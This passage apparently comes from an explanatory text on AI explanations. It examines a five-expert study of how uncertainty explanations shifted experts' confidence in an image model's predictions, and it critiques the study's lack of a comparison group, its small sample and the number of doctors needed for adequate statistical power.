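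The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty scores. For wrong predictions with low scores, the effect was mixed. In four responses, confidence in a wrong prediction went up, and each time the expert said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. An explanation of uncertainty can evidently persuade people that the model is competent, and so make them more confident in a wrong answer.

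These are changes in stated confidence, since the experts did not make a second decision after seeing the explanations. Like the husky and wolf study, this one also had no comparison group, so some people might have changed their minds just from looking at the image again.

Five experts are also too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the 30 responses were independent, 12 of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 58%. They are not independent, because each expert gave six of them, so one unusually trusting person could have changed the result considerably. An uncertainty explanation that reduced doctors' agreement with wrong predictions from 40% to 30% would matter a great deal in a hospital. If each doctor judged one wrong prediction, an experiment would need about 360 doctors with the explanation and 360 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.
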